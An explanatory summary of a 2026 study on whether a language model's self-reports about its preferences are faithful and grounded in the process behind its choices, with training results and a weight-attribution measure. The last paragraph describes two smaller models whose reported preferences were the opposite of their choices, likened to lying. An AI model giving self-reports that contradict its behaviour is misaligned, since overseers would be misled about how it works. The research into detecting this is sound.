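Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two properties we might want in a self-report. It is faithful if it matches the system's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces that behaviour. A report could be faithful without being grounded if the system had separately learned the right description of its behaviour.

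Researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences about five attributes. They trained it only on which option each character would choose. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences inferred from its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences.

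Both kinds of prompt included an instruction to imagine being the character, for example "Imagine you are Prometheus". So "you" refers to a character, but the reported preferences exist only in how the model chooses for that character. The comparison works because both prompts name the same character. If one had named Prometheus and the other had been about the model itself, a difference between the answers would not have shown that the report was wrong.

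To look for a common cause, Atkinson and colleagues added a small set of trained weights to the model for each new character. They estimated how much each part of this addition contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences, and compared the two patterns. Across 32 pairs of trained models, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with faithful reports and 0.08 for those with unfaithful ones. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. Faithful models needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many parts as unfaithful ones to recover a given share of the full effect.

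The measure does not require reading the reports, and Atkinson and colleagues say it would still apply if a model reported its preferences in a language nobody could understand. In that sense, it compares a report with behaviour without identifying the content of either. But they first had to choose prompts about the same character's preferences, and had to read the reports to find out which models were faithful.

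A common cause also doesn't guarantee that a report is true. A liar consults its belief in order to say the opposite, so its statement and its behaviour may both depend on that belief. Atkinson and colleagues found a pattern that at least resembles this in two smaller models, whose reported preferences tended to be the opposite of their choices. The researchers don't know why. To tell such a report from a faithful one, a tester has to know the report's content.
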